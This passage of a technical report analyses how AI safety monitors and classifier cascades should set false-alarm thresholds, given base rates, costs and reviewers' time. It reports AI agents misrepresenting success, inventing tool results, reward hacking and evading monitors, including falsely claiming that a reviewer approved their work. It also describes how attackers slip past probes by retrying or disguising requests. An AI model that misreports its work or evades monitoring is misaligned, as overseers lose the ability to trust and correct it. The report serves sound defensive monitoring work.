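The probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 have almost the same AUROC, but the probe detects twice as many of the steps. The text monitors are at a disadvantage because they give whole-number scores from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1 Sol gave many harmless steps the maximum score, and its provider blocked the requests for others, so no threshold could keep the FPR at 1%. Averaging several answers from each text monitor, as Bista and colleagues did for phishing, might recover some of the missed steps.

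The probe's 73% is somewhat optimistic for two reasons. The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the test. They also compared three follow-up questions on these transcripts before choosing the one for the main results, which asks about actions "towards a hidden side task".

In SHADE-Arena, a second set of sabotage tasks, the type of probe made a large difference at strict thresholds. FAR.AI's four types of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on the same Qwen agent, but at a 1% FPR, one detected 21.8% of the steps and another detected 73.0%.

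On politically sensitive questions, all four types of probe separated the Chinese model Kimi K3's false answers from its truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. A second test used a related score and a threshold that flagged 5% of honest conversations like those used in training. Two probes caught every false answer, but the linear probe caught only 17%. None of the four flagged a truthful answer, so the linear probe's threshold was probably higher than it needed to be.

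### Training for the low-FPR region

A monitor uses only the left edge of the ROC curve, so a developer can train a probe for that region by optimizing partial AUC, the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. If the limit is 10%, only the highest-scoring 10% of harmless cases count, and lowering scores that are already far below the threshold doesn't improve partial AUC.

Gao retrained the activation monitor for refusals this way, with the FPR limit at 10%. Detection at that limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, although the full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A developer choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have kept the original, which performed worse at this limit.

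The same approach lowered detection at 5%, from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao does not identify the cause. One possibility is that a stricter limit leaves fewer harmless examples to learn from, so the probe fits the peculiarities of those few. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, so even the gain at 10% needs confirmation on new data.

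## What an alarm means when the target behaviour is rare

A probe that detects 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% FPR is better than most probes in the previous section, but nearly all of its alarms can be false when deception is rare. The fraction of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are deceptive.

### From the base rate to precision

Let *b* be the base rate. The monitor correctly flags a share *b* × TPR of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × FPR. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

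precision = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. For a service that produces a million answers a day, with 95% detection at a 1% FPR, it gives:

| Base rate | Deceptive answers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
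| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

As the base rate falls, correct alarms become rarer, but the number of false alarms barely changes because most answers in every row are harmless. At a base rate of 0.01%, someone who reads 100 alarms will find about one deceptive answer. Someone reading answers at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one.

The same rule is simpler in odds, the ratio of deceptive to harmless cases:

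odds after an alarm = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

The ratio TPR / FPR is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 95, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an answer shows the target behaviour by 95. At a base rate of 0.1%, an alarm raises those odds from 1:999 to 95:999, or about 1:10.5. If there is no alarm, the odds are instead multiplied by 0.05/0.99 and fall to about 1:20,000.

At a 1% FPR, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, even for a probe that catches every deceptive answer, so most alarms will be false if fewer than about 1% of answers are deceptive. For half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio has to be 999. A probe with 95% detection would need an FPR just below 0.1% to reach that.

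A stricter threshold can improve precision. In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the likelihood ratio from 60 to 350, which raises precision from 5.7% to 26% at a base rate of 0.1%. However, detection falls from 60% to 35%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious each type of error is and on who checks the alarms.

### Test sets with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers

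Suppose a researcher tests the 95% probe on 500 honest and 500 deceptive answers. It raises 475 correct alarms and five false ones, a precision of 99%. The base rate in this test is 50% because the researcher chose equal numbers of each. If the live answers resemble the test answers, the detection rate and the FPR carry over to live use, but precision also depends on the base rate and falls to 8.7% when the base rate is 0.1%.

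Balanced accuracy has the same limitation. The probe's balanced accuracy is 0.97 at every base rate in the table, and a second monitor with 99% detection and a 5% FPR also has a balanced accuracy of 0.97. But at a base rate of 0.1%, the second monitor's precision is only 1.9%, and it would catch 40 more deceptive answers a day than the probe while raising almost 40,000 more false alarms.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

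People who screen other people for deception have had this problem for much longer. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests, which the US Department of Energy was using to screen employees of its weapons laboratories. It includes an invented population of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than the research on polygraphs supports. The outcomes at two thresholds are:

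| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but clears eight of the ten spies. The report concluded that the choice between these two kinds of failure was unacceptable, and that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to an investigation.

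An appendix gives the number of false alarms for each correct one, for a test that catches 80% of the people it is looking for:

| Base rate | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 208 | 452 |
| 1% | 21 | 45 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

In a laboratory study where half the participants lie, the better test would raise nearly five correct alarms for each false one. With one spy per 1,000 employees, it would raise 208 false alarms for each correct one. At a stricter threshold in the appendix, which catches only 20% of spies, the better test raises 20 false alarms per correct one at the same base rate, and the weaker test raises 104. The weaker test's ratio of false to correct alarms is then about five times the better test's, up from about twice at the less strict threshold.

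The National Research Council also found that precision depends on what the test is meant to detect. Of the first 2,000 employees screened, 85 showed a "significant response" and then admitted to a minor infraction, such as "pillow talk". If the test was meant to detect serious security breaches, all 85 were false alarms, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. Some officials instead counted the admissions as successes and considered the programme highly accurate.

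But the investigators had also heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If so, the base rate for infractions was close to 100%, and interrogating 85 employees chosen at random might have produced almost as many admissions. Random alarms have a precision equal to the base rate on average, so a monitor's precision is impressive only if it is well above the base rate.

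The Energy Department later reduced its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but precision improves only if spies are more common among the people still tested.

### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

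Even if the software detects every intrusive record, it needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same FPR, a more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the FPR rises to 0.1%, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the FPR, not the detection rate, limits what such software can do. At the 1% FPR common in deception research, its precision would be 0.2%.

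Axelsson wanted high precision so that the site's only security officer, who probably has other duties, would keep trusting the alarms. He cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. If too many were false, the officer would learn to ignore the alarms, even on days with few enough to investigate them all. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more log records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

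The later paper *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting for a second alarm can help a great deal if the two are independent. At a base rate of 0.01%, two independent alarms from the 95% probe multiply the odds of deception by 95 × 95 = 9,025, which raises its probability to 47%.

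However, false alarms about the same user are often not independent. If a novelist's first chapter triggers a deception probe, the second may well too. If half the harmless users who trigger one alarm also trigger another, the second alarm multiplies the odds of deception by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the probability is still below 2%.

### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

A developer rarely knows the base rate, but does know what share of answers the monitor flags. That flag rate is *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR, which we can solve for the base rate:

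*b* = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the 95% probe flags 1.05% of live answers. If its FPR is exactly 1%, the estimated base rate is 0.05/94, or 0.053%. If its FPR is actually 1.04%, the estimate falls to 0.01/93.96, or 0.011%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points in the FPR therefore changes the estimate fivefold, and an FPR of 1.06% makes it negative.

No ordinary calibration set determines the FPR that precisely. Even with 10,000 harmless answers, the true FPR of a 1% threshold could be between about 0.8% and 1.2%, so the base rate could be anything from zero to 0.27%. An error in the detection rate changes the base-rate estimate much less. If the probe really catches only 60% of deceptive answers, the estimate rises from 0.053% to 0.085%.

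Reading a sample of the alarms gives a far more precise estimate of the base rate. A million answers with a flag rate of 1.05% produce 10,500 alarms. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 48 deceptive answers, then 4.8% of the alarms are correct, and the base rate is 4.8% × 1.05% / 95%, again 0.053%. Sampling error gives a range of about 0.04% to 0.07%. To get an equally narrow range from the formula, the developer would have to measure the FPR on about two million harmless answers.

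This method still relies on the detection rate, because the reviewers never see the deceptive answers the probe missed. It also works only for deception that reviewers can recognise, such as a false claim about a tool call.

Comparing two detectors can help estimate how many cases each one misses. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, used two methods to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. A language-model monitor found four cases and a rule based on high scores found three, but only two cases were the same.

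The monitor therefore caught two of the rule's three cases. If two-thirds is its true detection rate, and the two methods miss cases independently, the four cases it caught imply a total of six, one more than the two methods found together. The numbers are tiny. Subtle cases also probably escape both methods, so six is likely too low. METR likewise warned that its measured rate might be a significant underestimate.

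### Published rates of misbehaviour

The most detailed figures for everyday chat come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the deceptive kinds, it also read the written reasoning behind the answer.

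The last column below gives the precision of a hypothetical monitor with 95% detection and a 1% FPR for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Per 100,000 answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it isn't | 322.3 | 24% |
| Claiming to have completed a task that it hasn't | 259.1 | 20% |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 246.8 | 19% |
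| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 206.8 | 16% |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 35.2 | 3.2% |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 1.5% |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 1.1% |

These rates are also flag rates, because a model labelled the answers. If the model's FPR for invented tool results was 0.1% and its detection rate was 90%, the true rate would be about 120 per 100,000 instead of 206.8. The correction must be smaller for violent wrongdoing, because the model flagged only 0.016% of answers for it, so its FPR cannot be much above 0.016%.

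The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. People planning something harmful may be more common in some of those groups. The last two rows include only answers in which the model helped. A harm probe run on requests would also cover those the model refused, so its base rate is higher.

Failure rates on safety tests are a poor estimate of failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed harassment on 21% of these prompts, more than 300 times the rate of 0.063% in ordinary answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that error rates on the difficult prompts are not representative of average traffic.

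The system card also includes a pre-release estimate based on representative conversations. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model regenerate the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. The estimated harassment rate was about 47 per 100,000, fairly close to the 63 per 100,000 later measured in use.

For agents, published rates range from almost zero to almost 100%:

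- *Real coding sessions.* *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions. About 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitors. In some cases agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.
- *OpenAI's own coding agents.* OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal runs over five months, as SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported in March 2026. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.
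- *Benchmarks.* Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from an interpretability company, found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models on three tests for agents.

OpenAI's alert rate is below 0.01%, at least 200 times lower than the 2% in the study of coding sessions. The two figures are hard to compare because OpenAI's is the rate of alerts at a certain severity, while the study's is the share of sessions that contain a particular behaviour. The models and tasks probably also differed.

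The absence of top-level alerts is strong evidence against scheming only if the monitor would have detected it. If ten million runs produce no alerts, we can be 95% confident that the true alert rate is below about 3 in ten million. But if the monitor detects only 1% of scheming, the rate of scheming could be as high as about 3 in 100,000.

Goodfire's figures come from tests rather than ordinary use, and they cover a broad range of behaviour, including copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently. But similar rates could well occur while developers train agents on such tasks. At a base rate of 50%, 99% of the 95% probe's alarms are correct, and its misses become a larger problem than its false alarms. A developer who runs the same probe in training and then in a chat product should expect very different precision, even if its detection rate and FPR stay the same.

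### Why one base rate seldom fits

Base rates can change quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5.2 Thinking misstated or invented tool results in 65.0 of every 100,000 answers, less than a third of GPT-5.4's rate. With the 95% probe, the precision of alarms would be 5.8% at GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate and 16% at GPT-5.4's. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

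Forecasts of how often a model will show a particular behaviour can be badly wrong. Forecasters using GPT-5.2 conversations predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off browser calculations as searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, not to changes in what users asked.

The base rate also depends on the length of the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. If an agent has a 0.01% chance of misbehaving at each step, independently of the others, 0.1% of ten-step runs contain misbehaviour, compared with 4.9% of 500-step runs. A base rate per run is therefore useful only for runs of similar length.

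Overall precision can be misleading when base rates differ between users. Suppose half of a service's answers have a base rate of 0.01% and the other half 0.19%. The average base rate is 0.1%, and the overall precision of the 95% probe is 8.7%. But only 0.9% of alarms in the first half are correct, compared with 15% in the second.

Alarms may be no more trustworthy where misuse is more common, because the FPR may be higher there too. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected detects about 91% of short cyberattack requests and flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 131 among ordinary prompts but only 14 among security questions. If attacks make up 0.1% of ordinary users' traffic and 1% of security users' traffic, precision is about 12% in both groups, because the higher FPR among security users almost exactly cancels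 their tenfold higher base rate.

For harm probes, the base rate per request also differs from the base rate per user, because a determined misuser tries repeatedly. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users each send ten harmless requests a day, and ten misusers each send 50 dangerous ones. Then 0.05% of requests are dangerous, but 0.01% of users are misusers. The 95% probe raises about 475 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so 4.5% of its alarms are correct. If the false alarms are independent, they affect about 9,600 ordinary users, so only 0.1% of the users with an alarm are misusers.

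Counting alarms per user would help in this case. Almost all ordinary users have only one or two alarms, while each misuser has about 47. Only about 11 ordinary users would have three or more, so nearly half the users with that many alarms would be misusers. In practice the share would be lower, because security analysts and chemists can also trigger alarms repeatedly.

A misuser can also get past the probe by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of evading the probe, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A misuser who rewords each request after a refusal may need far fewer attempts.

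## Choosing the target rate from costs and follow-up checks

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. An operator can tolerate many if each one only adds a line to a log, but very few if each one blocks a user's request.

Published targets differ accordingly. Deception researchers usually allow a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca, and Cunningham and colleagues allow 0.1% on WildChat. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) allows 10% on ordinary harmless traffic, and McKenzie and colleagues accept 20% to 40% for a probe whose alarms only trigger further analysis. These round numbers are mostly conventions. Gao uses 5% and 10% and justifies having a limit by pointing to needless reviews and blocked requests, but did not measure their cost.

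The table applies three of these rates to a service that gives a million harmless answers a day. The price of an automatic check, $0.0003, comes from *StepShield* (2026), which used a small language model to check single steps of agents' runs. The human review times assume three minutes per alarm.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Cost of automatic checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.30 | 50 hours |
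| 1% | 10,000 | $3 | 500 hours |
| 20% | 200,000 | $60 | 10,000 hours |

A small model can check the alarms from a 20% FPR with little compute, but checking them by hand would require more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. If every alarm blocks an answer, even an FPR of 0.1% causes 1,000 needless refusals a day.

### The cost rule

A developer who can put a price on each error can calculate which scores to flag. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how common the score is among target cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with this score is a target case are

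odds = likelihood ratio × (target share / harmless share)

Flagging the case is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving it alone is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

P(target) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by P(harmless) and by the cost of a miss leaves the odds on the left. Substituting the first formula then gives the rule:

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (harmless share / target share)

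If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, the best threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. The relevant ratio is the increase in TPR from lowering the threshold, divided by the increase in FPR. TPR / FPR can't be used here because it averages over all the scores above the threshold.

In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 25 percentage points of detection and 0.9 points of FPR, a ratio of about 28. The next step, to 0.5, has a ratio of 5, and the step to 0.3 has a ratio of only 0.7. At a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless cases for each target case, so the rule gives:

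| One miss is as bad as | Required ratio | Best threshold | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 999 | none (never flag) | 0% |
| 10 false alarms | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 false alarms | 10 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20% |

For this probe, a 1% target makes sense if a miss is between about 36 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate is 0.01%, the range is 360 to 2,000.

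The cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. Flagging a case in a log that nobody reads prevents no harm, so it has little value even if false alarms cost little. Gao's formula for the value of a monitor accordingly starts with the benefit of detections and subtracts the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor.

The rule also requires realistic target cases, which are scarce for deception. Developers without them can still work backward from a proposed FPR to check whether the costs it implies are plausible.

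### What the Gemini weights imply

Kramár and colleagues weight the FPR on ordinary prompts at 50, the rate of missed attacks at 5 and the FPR on hard negatives at 2. They explain that real attacks are very rare, that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, and that they accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

These weights multiply error rates, not individual errors, so they already reflect how common each kind of prompt is. Under them, a prompt should be flagged if its likelihood ratio is above 50/5, or 10. At a base rate of 0.1%, one missed attack counts about 100 times as much as one false alarm, even though the false alarm rate has the larger weight.

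The low weight on hard negatives can be misleading in the same way. If security questions make up 1% of harmless prompts, one false alarm on a security question counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt (2/0.01 compared with 50/0.99). It counts for less only if security questions exceed about 4% of harmless prompts. This weight affected only the weighted error that the researchers used to rank their classifiers on the test data. It did not affect the thresholds, because the validation data used to set them contained no hard negatives.

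An appendix reports results from an earlier version of the study, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The required likelihood ratio was therefore 50. For the selected type of probe, the error rates were:

| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, hard negatives | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.48% | 1.64% |
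| Missed short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Kramár and colleagues considered the miss rate under the old weights extremely high and changed them, so they decided how heavily to weight a miss partly by looking at the resulting error rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, the old weights would result in about 4,900 fewer false alarms than the new ones per million ordinary prompts and short attacks, but 81 more missed attacks, or about 60 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the weights also determine which of 100 trained versions of the probe the researchers keep.

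The weights also change which classifier ranks first. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a verdict instead of a score, so its error rates are the same under both weightings. It has the lowest weighted error when misses have a weight of 5, but only the eighth lowest when they have a weight of 1. An attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks ranks third at that lower weight.

### How a second check raises precision

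A cascade allows many false alarms at first because a second classifier checks them. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, 1,000 of them deceptive. The first stage is a probe with 95% detection and a 5% FPR, and the second is a language model with 90% detection and a 1% FPR:

1. The probe scores all the answers and flags 950 deceptive and 49,950 harmless ones. Precision is 1.9%.
2. The language model reads only these 50,900 answers, about 5% of the total.
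3. It flags 90% of the deceptive ones, or 855, and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 500. Precision is now 63%.

The language model alone would have flagged 900 deceptive and 9,990 harmless answers, a precision of 8.3%. The cascade catches 45 fewer deceptive answers but raises a twentieth as many false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. But the probe passes on the most suspicious-looking harmless answers, and these may well mislead the language model too. If the language model flags 10% of them instead of 1%, there are 4,995 false alarms and precision falls to 15%. In the worst case, the probe has already flagged all 9,990 harmless answers that the language model would flag on its own. The cascade then has a precision of 7.9%, slightly worse than the language model alone, and its only advantage is saving compute.

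Correlated misses are less of a problem. If the language model would also have missed the 50 deceptive answers that the probe misses, the cascade catches 900 instead of 855.

The best second stage is therefore one that makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, offers some evidence on false alarms. They found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They think this happened because the first stage removed many harmless prompts that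 the second would have flagged, and few harmful ones.

Some language models cannot serve as a strict second-stage check. In one test in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Google's Gemma 4 gave 63% of harmless runs the maximum suspicion score of 10, so any threshold that flags anything would flag those runs.

Developers should measure the FPR of the whole cascade instead of multiplying the two stages' rates. To show with 95% confidence that the combined FPR is below 0.05%, they need a control set of at least 5,990 independent harmless cases.

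### Anthropic's cascade

The system in Constitutional Classifiers++ was built to address weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier one, which checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers could split a harmful request across several functions in code, or tell the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that used less compute in front of it, and later a probe.

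The final version works as follows:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing.
2. If the score exceeds a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, before the sigmoid, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the combined score exceeds a second threshold, the system refuses. This happened to 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges passed on.

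These rates come from a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The 0.05% includes any harmful exchanges, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

Combining the scores preserves information that a yes-or-no output from the probe would lose. For example, if the classifier's score is −2, a probe score of 2 gives a combined score of 0.2, but a probe score of 1 gives −0.35.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. The table counts attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

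| System | Relative compute | Serious attacks found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate of serious attacks, but so few attacks succeeded that its lead over the other two exchange-based systems could be chance. The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

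### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

In the Gemini cascade, the probe alone decides the clearest cases. The system accepts a prompt if its probe score is at or below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above an upper threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The upper threshold must be strict because prompts the probe flags get no further check.

To find the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model deciding every case. They then hand cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing the end where each saved call adds the least error. The best cascade passes about 8% of cases to the language model according to one part of the paper, and about 3% according to another. The cascade can achieve a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

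McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases nearest the median probe score to a language model, then average the two scores. With one fine-tuned model, running it on only 40% of cases this way performed as well as running it on all of them. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly between the two classes. In traffic where only 0.1% of cases are targets, the median is a typical score for a harmless case, so this method would send ordinary chats to the language model.

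### Whether a loose first threshold is harmless

Anthropic argues that more false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. McKenzie and colleagues make the same argument for their probe, which detects only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). They consider this too weak for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users, but expect the probe to work well as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%.

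The extra alarms still cost compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost per case = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. They leave out harmful cases because these are so rare. *StepShield* likewise found that raising the share of misbehaving steps from 1% to 20% barely changed the share its first stage passed on, from 25.1% to 26.9%.

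When the first stage is a probe, it uses almost no compute, so doubling *f* nearly doubles total compute. If Anthropic's probe passed on 20% of traffic instead of 5.5%, the system's relative compute would rise from 3.5 to about 13. At 40%, it would be about 25, close to the 27.8 for the cascade without a probe.

A looser first threshold can also affect users. Suppose that in the worked example, raising the first stage's FPR from 5% to 20% increases its detection rate from 95% to 98%. With independent errors, the cascade then catches 882 deceptive answers instead of 855, but raises about 2,000 false alarms instead of 500. If final alarms lead to refusals, the change is worthwhile only if catching one more deceptive answer justifies about 55 more needless refusals and 5,550 more checks by the language model. The developer could raise the second threshold to reduce false alarms, but would lose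 some detections.

The main argument for a loose first threshold is that the second stage only checks what the first one flags. In the example, even a perfect language model could not recover the 50 deceptive answers that the probe missed. Attackers make this worse, because they only have to evade the weaker classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in their cascade without a probe low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

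### The limit set by reviewers' time

If people check the final alarms, their working hours also limit the flag rate. Five reviewers who each work seven hours a day and spend three minutes per alarm can read 700 alarms a day. For a service that produces a million answers a day, that is a flag rate of 0.07%. The cascade in the worked example produces about 1,355 alarms, almost twice as many as they can read. If they read 700 at random, they would find about 440 of the 855 deceptive answers that the cascade flagged.

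Reviewers should find more deceptive answers if they read the highest-scoring alarms first. But a fixed daily quota raises the effective threshold when there are more alarms, so they would leave more attacks unread during a wave of misuse. The developer could instead hire another reviewer, who would find about 88 more deceptive answers a day. The cost rule can help the developer decide whether that is worth a salary.

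Companies can also add more automatic stages before human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI's earlier monitoring of coding agents produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or only about seven a day, but OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

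Reviewers can look for misses by reading answers that the monitor did not flag, but this is slow when misses are rare. In the worked example, the cascade leaves almost a million answers unflagged, and 145 of them are deceptive. If all five reviewers did nothing but read unflagged answers, they would find about one miss every ten days.

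## What happens when the live data differ from the calibration data

The share of harmless cases that score above a fixed threshold can change, for example when the mix of topics or users changes. For the probe chosen in the Gemini study, the overall FPR would rise from about 0.76% to 3.7% if security questions grew from 1% to 50% of all harmless prompts, even though each prompt would still get the same score.

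The realised FPR (the rate on new data after the threshold is fixed) can also change when the data have a new format. For example, if a company gives its chatbot access to tools, the monitor has to score agент runs. The rate can also change when the company updates the monitored model, because the same text then produces different activations and the old probe gives it a different score.

If the live FPR changes, a developer can check whether the model is the cause by running the original calibration chats through the current model in their original format. If 1% of them still score above the threshold, the change probably comes from the traffic.

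### Targets and realised rates

Published results miss their targets in both directions:

| Monitor | Calibration data | Target | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, separate prompt and answer classifiers | WildChat | 0.1% | Live traffic | 0.073% refused |
| Same study, exchange classifier | WildChat | 0.1% | Live traffic | 0.038% refused |
| Same study, two-classifier cascade | WildChat, second stage only | 0.1% | Live traffic | 0.036% refused |
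| Gao, activation monitor for high-stakes conversations | 69 harmless cases | 5% | Test cases | 1.0% FPR |
| Same study, three monitors for agents given malicious instructions | 100 harmless cases | 10% | Test cases | 18.7% to 20.0% FPR |

Anthropic's refusals include any harmful exchanges that the classifiers correctly stopped, so the realised FPRs may be even lower. The cascade's figure doesn't cleanly test its target because Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the second stage as if it read all traffic, when it read only the 10% or so that the first stage passed on. The cascade refused an exchange only if it scored above both thresholds, so it would probably have refused less than 0.1% of WildChat too. The other two figures suggest that high-scoring conversations are more common in WildChat than in Anthropic's traffic.

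Gao's agent monitors erred in the more obvious direction, raising too many false alarms. The activation monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which gives an average true FPR of about 5%, but the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Both groups had the same agent and type of attack, but the users' tasks differed, which may have been enough to shift the scores.

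The 1.0% for high-stakes conversations does not show a similar shift. Gao's cautious rule set the threshold at the highest of 69 harmless scores. Without a shift, a new harmless case would exceed that threshold once in 70 times on average, or 1.4%.

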